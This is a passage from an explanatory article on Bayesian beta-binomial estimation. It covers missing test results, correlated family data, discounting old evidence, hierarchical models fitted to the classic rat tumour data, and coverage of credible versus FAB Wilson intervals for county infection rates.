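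If the clinic knows the recording rates, it can divide each count by its own rate before calculating the proportion. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) addresses the same problem in document searches, where a lawyer wants to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found. In one scenario, the search finds 1,000 relevant documents among the 2,000 it returns and misses 3,000 among the other 100,000. A reviewer who reads 100 documents from each group would typically find 50 relevant ones in the first and 3 in the second. Combining those counts directly gives 50 of 53, or 94%. Scaling each count up to the size of its group gives the correct share, 1,000 of 4,000, or 25%.

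Scaling the counts roughly corrects the estimate but doesn't recover the lost information. If the clinic added 5 to β for every recorded negative, the posterior would have roughly the right centre but would be too narrow, because four of those five would be unseen results counted as observations.

When the recording rate is unknown, no amount of data can determine θ. Suppose a registry covers a population of known size and lists each infected person with the same unknown probability. The share of the population on the list estimates only the product of θ and that probability. *On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable binomial model* (Marchand and Jones, 2026) analyses this case with uniform priors on both factors. With 50,000 successes in 100,000 trials, the product is almost certainly very close to 0.5, but each factor could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1, with a mean of 0.72. Even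 with unlimited data, each factor would still have a standard deviation of about 0.14.

The problem is worse when the product is smaller. If the registry listed 15% of the population, θ could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, and with uniform priors its mean would be 0.45. That mean depends on the priors, so doctors who thought most infections went unrecorded could reach a very different answer from the same list.

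A separate survey can resolve this. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA* estimated from a household survey that 3.9% of residents had antibodies in August 2020, and concluded that routine testing had missed about four in five infections. That fraction may not apply elsewhere, or even in the same county a few months later. Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* points out that reported cases over-represent severe illness and depend on how easy it is to get a test.

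### Patients who come in families

Suppose all the results are correct and complete, but the 20 patients are four families of five. The more strongly the results are correlated within families, the less information these patients provide compared with 20 unrelated patients.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the results of two members of the same family, for a given base rate. As in the beta-binomial distribution, this correlation inflates the variance of the number of positives among m relatives by a factor of

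1 + (m − 1)ρ

For families of five with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 20 patients carry about as much information as 20/3, or 6.7, independent ones. If whole families were always infected together, the 20 patients would count as 4 independent ones.

As an approximation, the doctors can divide their counts by the same factor and add 1 positive and 5.67 negatives instead of 3 and 17. The posterior is then Beta(3, 23.67), with a mean of 0.113 and a standard deviation of 0.060, compared with 0.125 and 0.052 for 20 independent patients. The data get a quarter of the weight instead of half.

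Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. For 200 people from one village with a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 10.95, so they count as about 18 independent people. Testing more people in that village would help little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 20. The doctors would learn more from testing a few people in each of several villages.

Surveys often report an effective sample size for this reason. This number also falls when researchers give some people more weight than others to match the population. The King County survey, for example, had participants from 727 households and an effective sample size of 589.

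Shrinking the counts requires a value for the correlation, and four families are too few to estimate it reliably. The method also uses only totals, so three positives in one family give the same shrunken counts as one positive in each of three families. That loses information, because the first pattern suggests that the infection spreads at home and the second suggests that it doesn't. A fuller model would give each family its own rate.

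### A base rate that changes

The base rate of an infection can double in a month. The ordinary update gives a result from five years ago the same weight as one from this morning, so the posterior keeps narrowing around an average of past rates.

A simple remedy is to discount the old counts before adding the new ones. Each month, the doctors multiply α and β by a number d between 0 and 1, then add that month's x positives and n − x negatives:

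new α = d × old α + x

new β = d × old β + n − x

This is the power prior again, with last month's posterior in place of an earlier study. With n patients a month, the total count α + β settles at n/(1 − d). A clinic that tests 20 patients a month and keeps 80% of the old count therefore never has more than about 100 patients' worth of evidence.

Suppose the rate has been 0.10 for five years and then jumps to 0.30. The table shows what happens on average, and how much the estimate would vary by chance if the rate had not changed.

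| Share of old count kept each month | Total count | Standard deviation of the estimate while the rate is 0.10 | Estimate six months after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no discounting) | 1,220 and growing | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | about 400 | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.022 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.039 | 0.30 |

Without discounting, the doctors would still put the rate at 0.12 after half a year in which 30% of their patients tested positive. Keeping only half the count each month fixes that, but the estimate then swings by about four percentage points even when the true rate is constant. Discounting also throws away good evidence whenever the rate is stable, and the doctors' uncertainty stops shrinking no matter how long they keep testing.

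The right d depends on how fast the rate changes, which the doctors may not know either. They can compare several values by using the beta-binomial distribution to calculate how probable each month's count was, given the discounted counts from earlier months. A value of d that repeatedly made the actual counts improbable is a poor choice. If sudden jumps are rare, though, the past few years may contain none. The comparison will then favour a d close to 1, which will be too high when a jump does happen.

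Discounting can also go wrong when testing stops. If the clinic with d = 0.8 closed for two years, its total count would fall from 100 to about 0.5. With a mean of 0.10, the distribution would then be roughly Beta(0.05, 0.42), which is U-shaped, with most of its probability very close to 0 or 1. The doctors should be less sure of the rate after the gap, but they have no reason to think that almost nobody or almost everybody is now infected. They can avoid this by discounting only the patients' results and leaving the original Beta(2, 18) unchanged. After a long gap, the distribution then returns to what they believed before they tested anyone.

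## Learning the prior from similar groups

The doctors chose Beta(2, 18) because infection rates in similar populations had mostly been near 10%. If they have the counts from those populations, they can use them to estimate α and β instead of relying on judgement. Statisticians do this for hospitals, counties and repeated experiments, where each group has its own rate but the groups resemble one another.

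### When the rates really differ

Suppose the patient infection rates at a country's hundreds of hospitals follow a Beta(2, 18) distribution. Then 58% of the hospitals have a rate below 0.10, and 8% have a rate above 0.20. These percentages are shares of hospitals rather than degrees of belief.

For a hospital picked at random, the formulas for updating and prediction are the same as before. The two meanings of the distribution give different predictions when the patients come from different hospitals. If all 20 patients come from one random hospital, they share its θ, and the number of positives has a variance of 3.43. If each comes from a different random hospital, the results are independent, each with a 10% chance of being positive, and the variance is 1.8. But if Beta(2, 18) described the doctors' uncertainty about a single national rate, the variance would be 3.43 however they spread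 the patients among hospitals.

Testing more patients at one hospital makes the doctors surer of that hospital's rate, but it doesn't make the hospitals more alike.

### A separate rate for each group

The hierarchical beta-binomial model describes group j, with x_j positives among n_j patients, in three steps:

1. Two numbers, α and β, are the same for every group.
2. Each group's rate θ_j is an independent draw from Beta(α, β).
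3. Given θ_j, the count x_j has a binomial distribution with n_j trials.

Nobody observes the rates themselves, only the counts. Averaging over θ_j gives each count a beta-binomial distribution, so the likelihood of α and β is a product over all the groups:

L(α, β) = ∏ C(n_j, x_j) B(α + x_j, β + n_j − x_j) / B(α, β)

Given α and β, each group updates in the usual way to Beta(α + x_j, β + n_j − x_j). Its posterior mean is the familiar weighted average of the common mean, α / (α + β), and its own observed rate. The weight on the common mean is

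(α + β) / (α + β + n_j)

Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016), in *Rgbp*, use the term "shrinkage factor" for the fraction of the distance that a group's estimate moves from its observed rate toward the common mean. The estimate moves more than halfway if the group has fewer than α + β observations, and hardly moves if the group is very large.

In *Bayesian Hierarchical Model*, Li (2020) compares the hierarchical model with two simpler ones. One gives every group the same rate, which is the limit of the hierarchical model as α + β grows without bound. The other analyses each group separately, so it ignores what the groups have in common and cannot predict the rate in a new group. The hierarchical model falls between these extremes, and the data help determine where.

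### Seventy groups of rats

*Bayesian Data Analysis*, a widely used textbook by Gelman, Carlin and colleagues, gives a standard example. In a drug experiment, 4 of 14 female rats in the control group, which received no drug, developed a particular kind of tumour, a rate of 0.286. There are also results from 70 earlier control groups of the same strain, each with 10 to 52 rats.

The earlier groups had 263 tumours among 1,725 rats, or 15.2%. If every group shared that rate, we would expect two or three to have no tumours. Fourteen had none, so the rates must differ between groups.

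The quickest way to estimate α and β is to match the mean and variance of the 70 observed rates. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rat tumor example* gives a mean of 0.136 and a standard deviation of 0.103. The formula for the prior count then gives

α + β = 0.136 × 0.864 / 0.103² − 1 ≈ 10

and multiplying by the mean gives α = 1.356 and β = 8.615. AM207, a set of online course notes, gets 1.378 and 8.752 because it divides by 70 instead of 69 when it calculates the variance. R Documentation's *Tumor Incidence in Historical Control Groups and Current Group of Rats* rounds the estimate to Beta(1.4, 8.6). The new group's posterior is then Beta(5.4, 18.6), and its estimated rate falls from 0.286 to about 0.22.

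This shortcut shrinks the estimates too little, because observed rates vary more than true rates do. Even if every group had a true rate of exactly 0.136, the observed rates in groups of 20 would have a standard deviation of 0.077. Subtracting the variance that chance adds, which is about half the total, leaves a standard deviation of 0.074 for the true rates. That doubles the prior count to about 20 and gives roughly Beta(2.75, 17.5).

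| Tumours in group | Observed rate | Estimate with Beta(1.4, 8.6) | Estimate with Beta(2.75, 17.5) | Weight on the common mean with Beta(2.75, 17.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.068 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.67 |
| 4 of 14 (the new group) | 0.286 | 0.225 | 0.197 | 0.59 |
| 9 of 24 | 0.375 | 0.306 | 0.266 | 0.46 |
| 16 of 52 | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.260 | 0.28 |

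The group with 9 tumours in 24 rats has a much higher observed rate than the group with 16 in 52, but their estimates are almost equal. The first group's rate is corrected more because it is based on fewer than half as many rats.

### Estimating α and β, or giving them a prior

Plugging in single estimates of α and β, as above, is called empirical Bayes. The alternative is to give α and β a prior of their own, called a hyperprior, and update it on all the groups. Each group's posterior is then an average of beta distributions over the plausible pairs of α and β:

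p(θ_j | all data) = ∫∫ p(θ_j | x_j, α, β) p(α, β | all data) dα dβ

An extra level of priors changes the doctors' predictions when several groups share α and β, because a result in one group then changes the estimates for the others. For a single population, the extra level makes no difference once the doctors have averaged over it.

No convenient conjugate hyperprior exists, so a computer draws thousands of pairs of α and β from their posterior. Li does this for all 71 groups of rats, using a very spread-out hyperprior, and gets 95% intervals of 1.6 to 6.9 for α and 9.7 to 41 for β. Even with 71 groups, the prior count α + β is uncertain by a factor of about four. For a group with 4 tumours in 14 rats, the estimated tumour rate is 0.22 using the low ends of both intervals and 0.18 using the high ends.

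Empirical Bayes ignores this uncertainty, so its intervals are too narrow. The full variance of a group's rate has two parts:

variance of θ_j = average variance given α and β + variance of the group's mean as α and β vary

The plug-in method reports only the first part. For the new group of rats, the second part would add only a few per cent, because the rate is already very uncertain with only 14 rats. The choice of point estimate matters more here, since the uncorrected shortcut gives 0.22 and the corrected one gives 0.20.

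With few groups, the plug-in method can fail badly. Suppose five clinics each test 20 patients and find 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 positives. The average rate is 0.10. The counts have a variance of 1.5, less than the 1.8 expected from chance alone if every clinic had that rate. The corrected estimate of the variance between clinics is therefore zero, and the estimated prior count is infinite. Empirical Bayes then gives every clinic a rate of exactly 0.10, with no uncertainty.

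The data don't justify that certainty. These counts are only 2.6 times as probable if all five clinics share a rate of 0.10 as they are if the rates vary according to Beta(2, 18). Under Beta(2, 18), the clinic with 4 positives would have an estimated rate of 0.15.

A hyperprior avoids the zero-width interval, but someone has to choose it, and it can't be flat over all positive values of α and β. As α + β grows, the likelihood levels off at its value for a single shared rate instead of falling to zero, so a flat hyperprior would give a posterior with infinite area.

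The textbook's hyperprior, which *BDA lecture 7* also uses, is proportional to (α + β)^(−5/2). It is flat in the mean m and in (α + β)^(−1/2), which is roughly the standard deviation of the rates divided by √(m(1 − m)). Before any data, it makes a prior count α + β near 40 about a third as probable as one near 20, whereas the hyperprior behind Li's intervals makes it about twice as probable.

Gelman (2015) no longer likes such attempts at an uninformative hyperprior. With few groups, a flat prior can leave large differences between them plausible, so the estimates shrink too little. Empirical Bayes shrinks the estimates for the five clinics too much. Gelman would rather use weak prior information than none. The doctors know that infection rates differ between places, so they could use a hyperprior that makes prior counts in the thousands improbable.

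### Are the groups comparable?

The model treats the groups as exchangeable, so the doctors must have no reason, before they see the counts, to expect a higher rate in one group than in another. University of Helsinki's *Hierarchical models* illustrates this with divorce rates in eight American states in 1981. Seven of them had between 5.4 and 7.8 divorces per 1,000 residents. Someone who knew only this might reasonably guess about 6.5 for the eighth state. They would guess higher if they knew it was Nevada, where divorce was easy, and the actual rate there was 13.9.

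A state, a hospital or a group of rats belongs to many classes at once, and each class can have a different average rate. The doctors must decide whether to compare a small rural hospital with all hospitals, small ones or rural ones. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Toxicologists face it when they use old control groups. *Use of historical control data in carcinogenicity studies in rodents* (1984) holds that the most appropriate comparison is always the control group from the same experiment, though older groups can help with rare tumours or borderline results.

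In the rat data, the 12 earlier groups with at least 46 rats had tumours in 21% of their animals, compared with 12% in the 58 smaller groups. The larger experiments may have lasted longer or come from different laboratories, which could explain the difference. The new group has only 14 rats, so the smaller groups are probably a better comparison. Fitting the prior to only those groups gives about Beta(2.4, 17.2) and lowers the new group's estimated tumour rate from 0.197 to 0.189.

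The usual reply to the reference-class problem is to put such features into the model. Tak and colleagues let the mean depend on them. With one feature z_j, such as the size of the experiment, and a prior count s,

θ_j ~ Beta(s m_j, s(1 − m_j)), where log[m_j / (1 − m_j)] = b₀ + b₁ z_j

The data determine b₀ and b₁ along with s. Each group's estimated rate now shrinks towards the rate predicted from its z_j instead of towards the overall mean. The groups need to be exchangeable only after allowing for z_j. If the relevant feature is the laboratory, AM207 suggests giving each laboratory its own α and β and adding another level to describe how the laboratories vary.

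The model also has some protection against unrecorded features. If these features make the rates differ widely, the estimated prior count falls, and each group's estimate depends more on its own data. But this protection depends on the spread across all the groups, so it doesn't help much when one unusual group is among many similar ones. The shrinkage factor depends on a group's size and not on how far its rate is from the mean, so the model shrinks Nevada's rate by the same factor as that of any other state with the same amount of data.

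Adding features can't fully solve the problem either. Seventy groups are enough to estimate the effects of only a few features, and someone has to decide which to include. If no other state has Nevada's divorce laws, we can't use the other states to estimate how much those laws raise the rate.

### Coverage for a particular group

Credible intervals with the right coverage on average can still have poor coverage at unusual rates, as with the doctors' Beta(2, 18) prior. If a hospital has such a rate, its intervals have poor coverage in every survey, and it may be the one a regulator is looking for.

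Tak and colleagues' software checks coverage by simulating new data from the fitted model and counting how often the intervals contain the true rates. This can reveal a poor approximation or a plug-in interval that is too narrow, but it can't show what happens if the fitted model is wrong, because the simulated groups all come from that model.

*Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (Lei and Si, 2025) studies coverage at particular values of θ, using a normal prior for the log-odds instead of a beta prior for θ. Stan's guide to repeated binary trials presents both priors as ways to share information between groups. The log-odds prior isn't conjugate, so the beta formulas and exact shrinkage factor don't apply, but like the beta prior, it pulls estimates for small groups towards a centre.

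Lei and Si first fix the prior for the log-odds at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which centres θ on 0.5. With this prior, the 95% credible intervals reach 95% coverage only for true rates between about 0.24 and 0.75. Average coverage, with all rates from 0 to 1 weighted equally, is 0.81 for groups of 5 and 0.88 for groups of 50.

Those averages are low partly because they weight all rates equally. Rates below 0.12 or above 0.88 therefore get about 25% of the weight, although their total probability under the prior is only 5%.

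To improve coverage for individual groups, Lei and Si adapt "Frequentist, but Assisted by Bayes" (FAB) intervals. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. A FAB interval splits the 5% unevenly, using the prior to choose a split for each θ that should make intervals shortest where θ is most likely to be. The total chance of error stays at 5% for every θ, so a bad prior makes the interval longer but doesn't reduce its coverage. This guarantee is exact for normally distributed data but only approximate for counts.

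The method was tested on simulated infection data for 30 ZIP codes, based on a hospital system's Covid-19 tests. When the simulated rates were similar in neighbouring areas, the FAB version of the Wilson interval had on average 1.13 times the coverage of the model's credible intervals and 1.75 times their length. The ordinary Wilson interval, which uses no information from other areas, had similar ratios of 1.12 and 1.71. When the areas varied independently, the ordinary interval had slightly higher coverage than the FAB version and was slightly shorter. Nearly all the improvement in coverage over the credible intervals therefore came from using a Wilson interval, not from the Bayesian adjustment.

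The same pattern appears in their estimates for real counties. The observed rates below are weighted to match each county's population.

| County | Tests | Observed rate | Credible interval | Wilson | FAB Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 39 | 0% | 0.8% to 1.8% | 0 to 9.0% | 0 to 9.0% |
| 17 | 59 | 0.9% | 1.0% to 1.9% | 0.1% to 7.7% | 0 to 7.7% |
| 13 | 1,644 | 1.0% | 1.1% to 2.0% | 0.6% to 1.6% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
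| 54 | 1,027 | 0.2% | 0.9% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 0.8% | 0 to 0.9% |

The credible interval for county 47 gets almost all its precision from the other counties and the features in the model. With only 39 tests, the county's own data can't rule out a rate of 8%. County 54 has over a thousand tests, yet its credible interval lies entirely above its Wilson interval. Nobody knows the county's true rate, so the model may be correcting for an unrepresentative sample, or it may be pulling an unusual county too far towards the others. A health department could reasonably use the credible intervals to plan across all the counties, but it should find out why the two intervals disagree before acting on county 54 alone.
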